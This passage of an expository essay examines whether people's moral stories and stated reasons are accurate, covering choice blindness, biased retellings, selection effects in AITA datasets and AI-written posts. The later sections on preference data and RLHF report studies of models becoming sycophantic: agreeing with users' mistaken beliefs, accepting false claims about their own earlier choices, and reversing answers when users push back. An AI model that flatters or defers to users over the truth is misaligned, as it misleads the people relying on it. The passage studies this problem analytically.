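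Most of the students whom Haidt and colleagues interviewed thought it was wrong for the brother and sister in the story to have sex. When students mentioned the risk of birth defects or emotional harm, the interviewer pointed out that the siblings had used contraception and that the story ruled out emotional harm. Many eventually said that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but still knew it was. Haidt took this as evidence that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards, much as a lawyer argues for a client.

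Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, replied that the students had reasons that the interviewer had set aside. Participants in their own studies tended not to believe the story's stipulation that the siblings would come to no harm. Others held that incest is wrong in itself, which is a reason even if no further reason supports it. Once Royzman and colleagues excluded people who endorsed either reason, too few dumbfounded people remained to be statistically significant.

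McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020) objected in *Reasons or Rationalizations* that people may endorse a reason because a researcher shows it to them. They counted a reason as someone's own only if the person both endorsed it and had mentioned it without help. In two further studies, they also checked whether people applied the reason consistently to other cases. By this stricter test, some people were dumbfounded after all.

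Royzman and colleagues are persuasive about the original interviews, because it is reasonable to disbelieve a far-fetched story. McHugh and colleagues point out that agreeing with a reason is weak evidence of having acted on it, which matters more for datasets. Participants in all these studies were also judging invented strangers. People explaining their own conduct have more information, but also more to lose by admitting they had no reason.

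Hall and colleagues noticed that their own results posed a problem for Haidt's account. If people have strong moral intuitions, reading the opposite of their view under their own rating should have felt wrong to them, but often it didn't.

### An interview about the moment of choice

Nisbett and Wilson had accepted that coaching might improve people's reports. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested this by repeating the experiment with swapped faces on 30 students. Each student made 15 choices and explained six, and the researchers had swapped the photograph for three of those six. For two of the three, the researcher handed over the swapped photograph and asked why the student had chosen it, as in the original experiment. For the third, the researcher left the photograph face down and first conducted an elicitation interview.

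In this kind of interview, the interviewer helps the person return to one moment by having them recall what they saw and heard, then asks questions that don't suggest an answer, such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?" and "What do you look at first?" The interviewer never asks "why", because that question invites justifications. If the person drifts into generalities, the interviewer brings them back to the moment. These interviews lasted between 17 and 45 minutes and produced about 2,900 words on average, compared with 208 for an ordinary explanation.

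Students detected about 80 per cent of the swaps after an elicitation interview and 33 per cent without one. Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware with expert help.

The difference is large, though the sample was small and the interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped. Students reported only about a third of the swaps after an interview as soon as they turned the photograph over. For most of the other swaps they detected, they first mentioned noticing something when questioned at the end of the experiment.

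A bigger problem is that people can detect a swap by remembering the face, without knowing why they preferred it. A student who has spent half an hour describing a woman's eyes and mouth will probably notice that the next photograph shows somebody else, but might still be wrong about whether her eyes were the reason for the choice. The experiment had no group that spent equally long talking about the face in some other way, so it can't separate better memory from better insight.

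It is still useful evidence for anyone collecting moral narratives. Many false reasons in the choice blindness experiments came from a mistaken belief about what the person had chosen, and the interview made that mistake much rarer. Before anyone asks the nurse to justify herself, an interviewer could ask where she was standing when she saw the missed check, what she looked at and what she did next.

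### Reporting what mattered most

To check whether a stated reason is correct, researchers need independent evidence of what drove the choice. Morris, Carlson and colleagues got this evidence in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) by having each person make 100 similar choices. In two studies, people chose between hypothetical homes to rent. In a third, they chose between real films and would have to watch one of the trailers. The two options in each pair differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size and the quality of its kitchen.

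In the standard model of such choices, a person gives each attribute a weight *w* and each option a score *x* on that attribute. The value of an option is

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + ... + *w*₉*x*₉

and the person picks the option with the higher value. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality 0.20 and everything else zero. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.715. One that scores 0.5 and 0.9 is worth 0.555, so the person takes the larger home.

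After someone has made 100 choices, a computer can infer the attribute weights that best explain them. Morris and colleagues also allowed for common shortcuts, such as deciding based on a single attribute. Participants then reported the weights they thought they had used, and the researchers compared these with the inferred weights.

The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, where 1 would be a perfect match. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding people who used only one attribute lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. When 147 decision scientists predicted the result for homes, their average guess was 0.44, and the average among senior professors was 0.32.

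Morris and colleagues then repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders and got the opposite result. New participants saw all of one original participant's choices and earned a bonus for working out the weights. Their correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the original participants. So the original participants were not simply applying common beliefs about how everybody chooses, or inferring their reasons from their own behaviour as an outsider would.

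People were less accurate about their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. Accuracy about both weights and method ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. People who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate than others.

The conditions made accurate reporting easier than it is for everyday moral choices. A table listed the attributes, and the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Straight after the task, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and they had no reason to be ashamed of a preference such as wanting a large kitchen. Morris and colleagues suggest that people may be motivated not to know about biases in their social choices.

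In a student thesis, Farber (2026) found a much weaker match between people's reports and their choices for food. After 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes, 471 people ranked the attributes by importance. The top of this ranking matched what their choices implied for only 12.9 per cent of them. Some of the contrast may come from the measures, since 27 choices give a rougher estimate of nine weights than 100 do, and an exact match is harder to achieve than a high correlation. But people may also find it harder to be honest with themselves about an attribute like sugar than about one like floor space.

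Attention might explain some of the disagreement between the sceptics and their critics. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, compares introspection to an experiment in which people concentrating on a task fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. He suggests that people may likewise miss some of their own mental processes because they are attending to something else, and could learn to notice them with training. He calls the evidence so far limited and suggestive. He also says that noticing these processes would be difficult because they are over in a fraction of a second, people are busy with the choice itself, and what they find may be upsetting.

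If he is right, the nurse was badly placed to learn her own reasons. She was watching a patient and a colleague, and nobody had told her to observe herself deciding. Researchers also can't test her reason as they tested the reasons for choosing homes, because a single choice is consistent with many ways of weighing the considerations. She might have stayed silent because she cared greatly about her colleague, feared her colleague's temper or dreaded the paperwork. A researcher could give her 100 invented cases that vary these factors, but her choices on paper may differ from her choices at work.

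### When an invented reason is still informative

In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman accepts that people often act first and then invent the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. But he asks why people would have evolved to do this, and then to adopt the invented reasons as their own, if it were only a mistake.

Cushman points out that people act not only on reasoning but also on habit, instinct and social norms, which can contain useful information that the person has never put into words. A person can extract some of that information by asking what beliefs and desires would justify an action, and then use it in later reasoning. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction because no such reasoning took place, but the beliefs may be true and the desires worth having.

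Suppose the nurse has worked for years on a ward where managers suspend anyone who makes a mistake, and she has learned to keep quiet without thinking about it. On the night in question, she acts from habit. Later she explains that she didn't want to get her colleague into trouble. This is false as a report of what moved her, but it contains a true belief about what happens to nurses who get reported. Her explanation may also become true later. If she adopts the reason, she may keep quiet the next time to protect a colleague, or speak up on a ward where managers are more forgiving.

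In a commentary, the philosophers Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel objected that Cushman's definition leaves out the most typical cases of rationalization and hides some of the harm rationalization does. People often rationalize a conclusion because they want it to be true. If the nurse was really afraid of her colleague, explaining her choice as kindness would preserve no wisdom from her habits and would help her avoid noticing her fear.

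Cushman's argument also depends on people explaining actions they actually took. When Hall's participants defended a view they had rejected minutes earlier, they were explaining a mark on a page, not extracting anything from the processes that produced their original rating. The same applies to a narrator who misremembers what they did.

Even a sound habit can support several reasons. The nurse's silence might reflect that managers are harsh, that reports achieve nothing, or that her colleague holds grudges. She will probably give whichever reason sounds best, and a reader can't tell which others she passed over. So an invented reason may be good evidence of what the teller believes and values now, but poor evidence of why they acted. It is more useful to a developer who wants to learn people's present values than to one who wants to know how people decide.

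### Are attended criteria hard to fabricate?

Moral Graph Elicitation relies partly on the claim that people can't easily make up what they attend to when following a value they haven't lived by. Klingefjord and colleagues claim only that values described this way are "somewhat more difficult to fabricate". They were mainly worried about sincere people who adopt a value after a rousing speech or under social pressure, and left deliberate manipulation for later work.

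As evidence, they had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was, then compared the ratings with survey answers about whether the values participants had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. Ideological participants were as satisfied as everyone else. This suggests that the interview didn't alienate them, but it isn't evidence that these participants had acted on the values they submitted. Many of Hall's participants were also content with opinions that were the reverse of their own.

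The best support for the claim comes from people's choices between homes and between films. Outsiders who had seen every choice and could earn money for accuracy still knew less about what had mattered than the people who had chosen, so first-hand experience provides information that is hard to get in another way. But the outsiders did fairly well on homes, where they had to match a particular person's weights. Making up a value is easier, because the interviewer has nothing to compare the invented criteria with and they only have to sound plausible.

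The swapped-faces experiment counts against the claim, because people described features that had supposedly attracted them in as much detail as when explaining a real choice. The detail in a values card is even weaker evidence, because GPT-4 writes the card. A language model can produce a convincing list of what to attend to when comforting a friend without ever having comforted one.

The values interview also differs from the method that worked for Petitmengin and colleagues, who kept people focused on a single moment and treated general statements as a sign that someone had stopped remembering. The values interview encourages such statements because participants are asked for a particular story only as a fallback. If they are asked about someone they admire instead, the card describes what they imagine that person attends to, so the argument from experience no longer applies.

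None of these experiments compared the criteria people gave for a real moral choice with a record of what they had attended to while making it. Three tests would help. Researchers could alter one criterion on a card that a participant had approved, return the card a week later, and see whether the participant objects. They could ask people to pretend during the interview to hold a value they don't live by, and see whether judges can tell their cards from sincere ones. They could also ask people to note what they are attending to while making a real decision, then interview them about it months later.

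Only the last of these would measure accuracy directly. It would also be the hardest to carry out, because writing down what they are attending to may change what people attend to, and perhaps what they choose.

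## How telling a story, and choosing to tell it, changes the record

By the time a researcher reads the nurse's story, she has probably told it several times, including to a friend over dinner and to a ward manager in private. These tellings can change what she says next, even if she remembers the night well and understands her own reasons.

To make a story out of a shift, she has to pick a starting point, leave out most of what happened and connect the rest. Her colleague was exhausted and she made no report. In the story, these two facts become "I didn't report her, because she was exhausted". The "because" adds a report of her reason to two reports of events. She also has to consider her listener, so the manager probably heard more about staffing levels and the friend more about how awful it felt.

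In *Spinning the stories of our lives*, Marsh and Tversky (2004) asked people to record how they retold events from their lives to others. Participants said they had exaggerated, played down, left out or added something in 61 per cent of their retellings but called only 42 per cent inaccurate, so they evidently did not think every such change made a retelling inaccurate. According to In-Mind's *Was that how it happened?*, they altered their accounts of 76 per cent of the events they told more than once, and said this was because their audiences differed. People can only report the changes they notice, so the true shares may be higher.

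### Coming to believe the told version

McGregor and Holmes (1999), in *How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events Over Time*, tested whether people come to believe a story they know is slanted. Students read 45 lines about a couple, Kim and Jim, whose relationship breaks down. The details were ambiguous; for example, Kim had once secretly visited an old boyfriend, but the text left out what happened there. The students listed everything that could make either person look bad. The researchers then assigned each student to act as Kim's lawyer or Jim's, and gave them 20 minutes to write a story in which their client was blameless. The students all knew that they had no choice of client.

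In one of these experiments, 99 students later gave their own opinions on a scale from −4 (all Jim's fault) to 4 (all Kim's fault).

| Time since writing | Jim's lawyers | Kim's lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | −0.74 |
| 6 weeks | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| 40 weeks | 0.90 | −0.13 |

A 20-minute exercise still seemed to affect students' opinions 40 weeks later, though only 39 students answered at that point. In another experiment, 57 students reread the full text of the evidence two weeks after writing, just before giving their opinions, but the two sides were still far apart (0.63 and −0.76). The effect was strongest among people who dislike ambiguity and almost disappeared among those who don't mind it.

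The stories changed people's opinions before they changed their memories. After two weeks, McGregor and Holmes found no slant in the details students recalled. After six weeks, students' recall favoured their client, and they were more likely to accept false details that favoured the client. By 40 weeks, they had forgotten nearly all the details but kept the opinion. Students who had found their story hard to write and unconvincing tended to side against their client, yet their memories still favoured the client. If the nurse has tried the excuse about exhaustion and found it weak, she may blame herself more but still remember her colleague's tiredness better than the rest of the night.

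A final experiment used real conflicts. Students described an incident in which someone close to them had hurt or angered them, then wrote it up either as their own lawyer or as an impartial reporter. Eight weeks later, the 18 lawyers rated the strength of their feelings about it at 4.7 out of 10, and the 17 reporters at 3.1. Since the average before writing was 5.6, impartial writing may have calmed people down more than partisan writing kept them upset. The experiment had no group that wrote nothing, so it can't separate the two. (It was meant to have a group that wrote as the other person's lawyer, but 6 of the 19 students in it refused.)

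In *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories*, Tversky and Marsh (2000) looked more closely at which facts people remember. In their first experiment, 75 students read about two new roommates, each of whom did nine sociable, nine annoying and nine neutral things. Some students then wrote a letter recommending one roommate to a fraternity or sorority. Others wrote to the housing office to complain about one, and a third group wrote down what they remembered about one. Twenty minutes later, everyone tried to recall the whole story.

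Of the nine facts about each roommate that suited their letter, the letter writers recalled an average of 4.46 for the roommate they had written about and 3.87 for the other. They also tended to misattribute the other roommate's actions to the one in their letter when those actions suited it. Both differences were small and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The third experiment gave clearer results. Its 62 students read about a murder with two suspects, and some wrote a prosecutor's closing speech against one of them. These students later recalled a larger share of the incriminating facts about that suspect than about the other, and made more errors that counted against him. Students who wrote a neutral account showed no such slant, though they included just as many incriminating facts, so practice alone does not explain the slant. Tversky and Marsh think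 that taking a side also gives people a framework, which they later use to search their memories and fill the gaps.

These students had spent five minutes reading about strangers, whereas the nurse lived through the night she describes. That should make her memory harder to distort, but she has also been telling the story for two years, rather than just once. Anyone who asks a forum to judge a quarrel is likely to write partly in their own defense. If a researcher interviews them a year later, the post may have become part of what they remember.

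### The narrator and the character

*Author as Character and Narrator* (Giorgi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tries to separate the teller's roles as narrator and character in 38,060 AITA posts. The forum had judged the teller not at fault in 76.5 per cent of these posts and at fault in the rest. The researchers studied the character mainly through the sentences in which the teller acts or is acted on, and the narrator through the wording of the whole post.

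Readers tended to clear characters who took action and had power over others, and to blame characters who had things happen to them. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that the blamed tellers were presenting themselves as victims. But they also cite Zhou, Smith and Lee, who found that readers more often cleared tellers who described themselves in the passive voice, so it isn't clear that sounding helpless hurts a teller.

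Narrators whom readers cleared used more concrete language, more words for family and home, and more "I". The researchers had expected "I" to go with blame, as a sign of self-centredness. Narrators whom readers blamed used more words for thinking and qualifying, such as "feel", "but" and "if". These differences are small, with *d* never exceeding 0.27 for single words and groups of words.

The word most strongly associated with blame was "edit", which people type when they add to a post, often because commenters have criticised them. In that case, the readers' reaction probably changed the wording, rather than the reverse. Subject matter could explain other results. A post about a demanding mother will contain "mom" and "house", and readers may have good reason to side with the teller more often in family quarrels than in dating ones. So the study doesn't show that the nurse could win readers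 over by writing "I" more often. It also doesn't show that concrete, personal stories are more accurate, since nobody checked what had happened.

### From an event to a dataset

A dataset can mislead even if every account in it is true, because most moral choices never become stories and most stories never reach a researcher. The person has to remember the event and think it worth telling. Marsh and Tversky found that people mostly talk about recent, emotional events. If the patient had gone home well, the nurse might never have mentioned the missed check, so patients are probably injured far more often in stories about missed checks than in missed checks overall.

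Next, someone has to decide to post. People who are sure they were right may see no need to ask, and those who are deeply ashamed may not dare to. Some posts then disappear because they break the forum's rules or because their writers delete them, perhaps after a harsh verdict.

Researchers remove many of the remaining posts. Xi and Singh left out deleted posts and those with fewer than 50 words or ten direct replies, which left 351,067. They then required replies of at least 15 words with a recognisable verdict, which reduced this to 51,803, and a reply that quoted the post, which reduced it to the 24,672 they studied. Giorgi and colleagues started with 959,996 threads and kept about 4 per cent, all of them long and much discussed, with a verdict that either cleared or blamed the teller. These filters suited the researchers' purposes, but they changed which kinds of conduct the datasets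 contain.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that people get into 10,000 conflicts and act justifiably in exactly half of them.

| Stage | Justified | Unjustified | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conflict happens | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| The person remembers it (80% of each) | 4,000 | 4,000 | 50% |
| The person posts it (10% and 5%) | 400 | 200 | 67% |
| The post survives deletion and filtering (75% and 50%) | 300 | 100 | 75% |

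In the finished dataset, three-quarters of the acts are justified, although every teller was honest and accurate. The odds of a justified act in the dataset equal the odds in real life multiplied by the ratio of the two survival rates:

1 × (0.80 × 0.10 × 0.75) / (0.80 × 0.05 × 0.50) = 3

Forgetting doesn't change the odds here because it removes the same share of both kinds. Starting with ten times as many conflicts would produce ten times as many posts, with the same odds of 3 to 1. A researcher who had only the 400 surviving posts couldn't infer the survival rates, and so couldn't recover the true 50 per cent. Selection is another possible reason why the forum clears most tellers. It could also have the opposite effect, if people post mainly when they suspect they were wrong.

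### When choosing to post looks like prejudice

Selection can also make readers look biased. Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024), in *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, studied 33,421 AITA posts whose writers had given their age and gender. The odds of blame were 2.21 times as high for men as for women. To work out why, the researchers drew a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

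- Gender and age affect what situations people get into.
- Gender, age and the situation affect whether people post about it.
- The situation affects the judgement.
- Gender may also affect the judgement directly, which would be prejudice.

Researchers see only the conflicts that people chose to post. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that men and women both act unjustifiably in half of their conflicts. Women post 10 per cent of the conflicts in which they were justified and 5 per cent of those in which they were not, while men post 10 per cent of both. Unjustified acts then make up a third of the women's posts and half of the men's. Fair readers would blame men at twice the odds of women, which is close to the real figure.

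Betti and colleagues tested for prejudice by using language models to pair posts by men and women about similar situations. Across the 699 pairs, the odds ratio for men being blamed, relative to women, fell from 2.21 to 1.52. People who knew the forum then rated 100 of the pairs and judged the situations similar in 63. In those pairs, readers had blamed the men 3 percentage points more often, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the other 37, the gap was 30 points, so most of the remaining difference seems to have come from poor matches.

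The study's title is more definite than this result supports, because the margin of error for the well-matched pairs runs from 10 points in the men's favour to 16 points against them. Across all the pairs, the researchers also found some bias against men in posts about friendship and relationships. They could match only the stories as told, so if a man and a woman describe the same quarrel differently, the comparison treats them as having been in different situations.

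### Accounts that are not testimony

Some posts describe events that never took place. Michet, in *The "genre" of too-strange-to-be-true drama stories on Reddit*, describes invented sagas whose writers sometimes post from several accounts, so that each character seems to give their own side. Accounts from both sides of a quarrel therefore do not guarantee that it happened. It would be hard to estimate how common invented posts are, because they can read just like true ones.

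Signs of unreliability in the text are a poor guide to whether an account can be trusted. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) includes an example from a post by someone who bought a badly patched-up truck, put off transferring the title and let the tolls mount up. The attached explanation cites the writer's admission of having been "vengefully self righteous", which a careful liar would have left out.

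Posts written by AI are easier to measure. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined 51 Reddit forums from 2022 to 2024, including r/AITAH, which is similar to AITA. Their detector compares the probability a language model assigns to a text with the probabilities it assigns to slightly altered versions, since the gap differs between human and machine writing. They counted only long texts that the detector rated at least 99 per cent likely to be machine-written. Such texts were rare overall but made up as much as 9 per cent in some forums in some months. Readers gave AI-written comments about as many votes as human ones, so voting is unlikely to filter them out.

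Newer figures are higher. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of another forum where people write about their own lives, ran 100 posts from each year through a detector called Pangram. It flagged none from 2020 to 2023, 6 from 2024 and 21 from 2025. Of those 21, 14 seemed to be entirely AI-written and 7 partly. The sample is small, so the true share for 2025 could be anywhere from 14 to 30 per cent. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports Pangram's own data for April to June 2026, in which 13 per cent of Reddit posts longer than 250 words were entirely AI-generated, compared with 3 per cent of shorter ones. AITA posts are usually long, so 13 per cent is the better guess for them, but the figure comes from the detector's maker and covers only what users of its browser extension read. Replies were 98 per cent human-written, which suggests AI has affected readers' verdicts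 less than the stories.

The increase in AI-written posts may also vary between forums. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) scored 274,411 posts and found that the share written by AI had risen by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in forums where people seek information than in hobby forums. This comparison cancels out the detectors' false alarms but does not show the total share of AI-written posts.

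False alarms matter most when AI-written posts are rare. The detector in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) wrongly flags 1.7 per cent of human Reddit posts. Suppose it also catches 90 per cent of AI-written ones. If 20 posts in 1,000 are AI-written, it will flag 18 of them along with about 17 human posts, so nearly half of the posts it flags will be human. If 200 are AI-written, it will flag 180 of them and about 14 human posts. Detectors are therefore better at showing trends than at judging single posts, and Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) makes the same distinction. False alarms are unlikely to explain the rise to 21 per cent, because Pangram's results for the early years of r/ADHD were clean.

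Deleting every flagged post could also remove a larger share of some groups' posts than of others'. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an older detector flagged 1.9 per cent of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5 per cent of posts by Reddit users in general. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may have been AI-written.

Even a perfect AI-text detector would only show who wrote the words, not whether the story is true. It might flag a nurse's true account because she had a chatbot tidy it up, and it would pass as human a post written by a teenager pretending to be a nurse.

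Scruples and the collections used by Giorgi and colleagues and by Xi and Singh all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they should contain almost no AI-written posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose posts from early 2025, which are more likely to include some written by AI.

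## What a model learns from distorted accounts

Even if a developer removed every invented and machine-written post, the remaining accounts would still contain honest people's mistakes. A model trained on thousands of these accounts mostly learns what they have in common, including any mistakes that many tellers share.

### Why a larger dataset keeps a shared error

Suppose each account of some quantity, such as how likely harm seemed at the time, equals the truth plus a shared bias *b* and a random error. If the random errors are independent, average zero and have variance σ², the expected squared error of the mean of *n* accounts is

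*b*² + σ²/*n*

The number of accounts appears only in the second term. The table shows what happens when *b* = 0.2 and σ = 1.

| Accounts | Error from bias | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.0425 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.0401 |

Beyond 25 accounts, most of the error is bias. Going from 400 accounts to 10,000 barely reduces the total error, whereas halving the bias with 400 accounts would bring it down to 0.0125.

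A bias of 0.2 is realistic for self-serving recall, since the average error in some of the experiments on dividing money was about that size on a similar scale. A bias of 0.4 would be closer for people who had given less than they thought fair, and it would leave an error of 0.16 however many of them a researcher recruited. Hindsight also contributes to *b*. If most of the stories people tell about missed checks are ones in which a patient came to harm, hindsight will raise most of their recalled estimates of the risk.

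*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the paid workers who rate AI answers. It suggests that long periods of distressing work could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction. The paper has no data on whether this happens, but averaging would not remove such a shift, even if the raters never influenced each other. If the raters' errors are also correlated, averaging reduces random error more slowly. When the errors in any two accounts have a correlation of ρ, *n* accounts reduce noise only as much as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 accounts are equivalent to about 99 independent ones.

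*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) compared random and consistent rater errors in a simulation. Some simulated raters added random variation of plus or minus 3 points to their scores, while others consistently scored up to 2 points too high or too low. The consistent errors did more damage to the model that learned from the scores, even though they were smaller.

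Victims and perpetrators slant their stories in opposite ways, so the average slant of a mixed collection might be close to zero. A language model trained on that collection can still learn a separate slant for each role, because it can usually infer the teller's role from the text.

### Preferences that people did not notice had changed

Developers also train models on people's judgements of the models' own answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A *reward model* learns from these choices to give each answer a score, and the developer then trains the main model to produce answers that score highly. Under the usual formula, known as Bradley-Terry, the probability that people prefer the first answer is

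1 / (1 + *e*^(*s*₂ − *s*₁))

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two scores. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a bias that raises both equally does no harm. A bias that favours one kind of answer over another does.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters would notice if their choices were swapped, as in the choice blindness experiments. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of AI answers and chose the better answer in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page showed them the rejected answer, labelled it as their choice and asked them to justify it.

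The workers missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91 per cent), and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of theirs. One worker, after choosing between two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors.

That kind of confabulation was less common than the 91 per cent figure suggests. In 42 of the 200 justifications (21 per cent), people described features of the swapped answer. In 69, they described the answer they had really chosen, as if they remembered it and hadn't noticed that the page showed a different one. Another 71 were too vague to classify. Language models did most of the classification, with manual checks.

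Wu also tested whether AI judges would be more reliable, by telling fifteen language models that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 per cent. But the models could reread their earlier reasoning. When the conversation contained only their choice, without the reasoning, acceptance rose significantly in four models, in one case from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Disagreement from the user had a much larger effect. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91 per cent of the time. Newer models may behave differently.

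### What swapped labels do to a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and one with 2 billion, on 160,800 human comparisons. Wu had deliberately swapped some of the labels, so that the rejected answer counted as the preferred one. Wu measured each model's accuracy, which is how often it scores the answer people preferred above the one they rejected, and its average margin, which is how much higher it scores the preferred answer on average.

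The smaller model's margin halved when Wu swapped 16.3 per cent of the labels, and the larger model's halved at 32.6 per cent. Accuracy changed much less. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the reduced margin.

Arithmetic explains most of this difference. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B. Randomly swapping 16.3 per cent of the labels reduces A's share to about 70 per cent. Most labels still favour A, so the model still ranks the two answers correctly, but with less confidence. Random swaps therefore weaken the preference the model learns without reversing it, as long as they affect fewer than half the labels.

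Swapping particular labels had a different effect. The table shows how often the smaller reward model's preferences differed from those of one trained on the unswapped labels.

| Labels swapped | Preferences that changed |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, the clearest cases | 23% |
| 30%, the closest calls | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Reversing the labels on the closest 30 per cent did almost as much damage as making half the labels wrong at random. This is worrying for moral narratives because a small distortion is most likely to change the verdict when the case is close. If readers are evenly divided over the nurse, a sentence about her colleague's exhaustion could decide the verdict. If many tellers add such excuses, they will shift the verdicts in many close cases in the same direction.

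Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half the training labels had been swapped, the chosen answers scored no better than random ones. Yet the model trained on those labels gave its own choices higher scores as the number of candidates grew.

These experiments all used preferences between AI answers, not life stories, and Wu swapped the labels deliberately. In ordinary data collection nobody swaps a rater's choice, so the recorded label is the one the rater gave, even if that rater would have missed a swap. The 91 per cent figure shows how little protection there would be if labels were changed, not how many labels in real datasets are wrong.

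Real preference data seems to contain systematic mistakes. For *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), people re-rated comparisons from the collection Wu used. They disagreed with the original label in 33 of 100 randomly chosen pairs, and in 55 of 100 pairs that software had flagged as likely to reward flattery. Some of these disagreements may be differences of opinion, but random mistakes alone would not explain the higher rate in the flagged pairs.

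### How training can strengthen a bias

A model can end up more biased than the people it learned from. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this mathematically for the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. In idealised RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developer optimises, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

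Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, and every answer that agrees earns 0.2 more reward than every answer that corrects the user. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^(0.2β). With the raters' preference unchanged, the model agrees 55 per cent of the time when β = 1, 73 per cent when β = 5, and 88 per cent when β = 10.

Collecting more labels would not help, because the problem arises even when Shapira and colleagues assume an unlimited supply of them. But it may not arise every time most raters prefer agreement, since a few cases in which they strongly prefer a correction can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer agreement.

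To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took a set of prompts that each contained a user's mistake, and used publicly available reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. For roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates increased agreement on those prompts but reduced it on the others. So optimisation can strengthen a good tendency as well as a bad one, depending on which answers the reward model scores higher.

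The questions were factual, so each had a correct answer to compare with. If raters prefer replies that side with the person telling a moral story, a similar process could teach a model to take that person's side, but this is an inference.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, since people may prefer an answer that repeats their own mistake. People are in this position when they rate a chatbot's advice about their own quarrel and, to some extent, when they approve a values card based on their own story. AITA avoids the problem because strangers judge the stories.

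### Why the data alone cannot reveal the bias

A developer who knew *b* could subtract it, but the accounts alone are not enough to work it out. Suppose a thousand nurses recall how high a risk seemed, and their answers average 26 per cent. The true average could have been 11 per cent with a bias of 15 points, 20 per cent with a bias of 6, or 26 per cent with no bias. All three combinations predict the same accounts. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) likewise argues that in scientific datasets, other measurements can outweigh a random error, but no purely statistical method can distinguish the truth from a systematic error that most of the data share. Finding such an error takes outside knowledge, such as the laws of physics or a record of where each value came from.

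Inferring what people value from what they do is even harder. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of a reward function *R*, which represents their values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into actions and includes all their biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour is compatible with any values, given a suitable planner, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

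For example, all of these explanations fit any behaviour perfectly:

- The person values doing exactly what they do, and does it competently.
- The person values nothing and acts mechanically.
- The person values the opposite of everything they do and gets every choice wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot rule out the absurd explanations by choosing the simplest one, because the absurd explanations are among the simplest. Even if the observer found the sensible explanation, reversing both the values and the planner would produce another that predicts the same behaviour and is almost as simple, since it only adds two minus signs.

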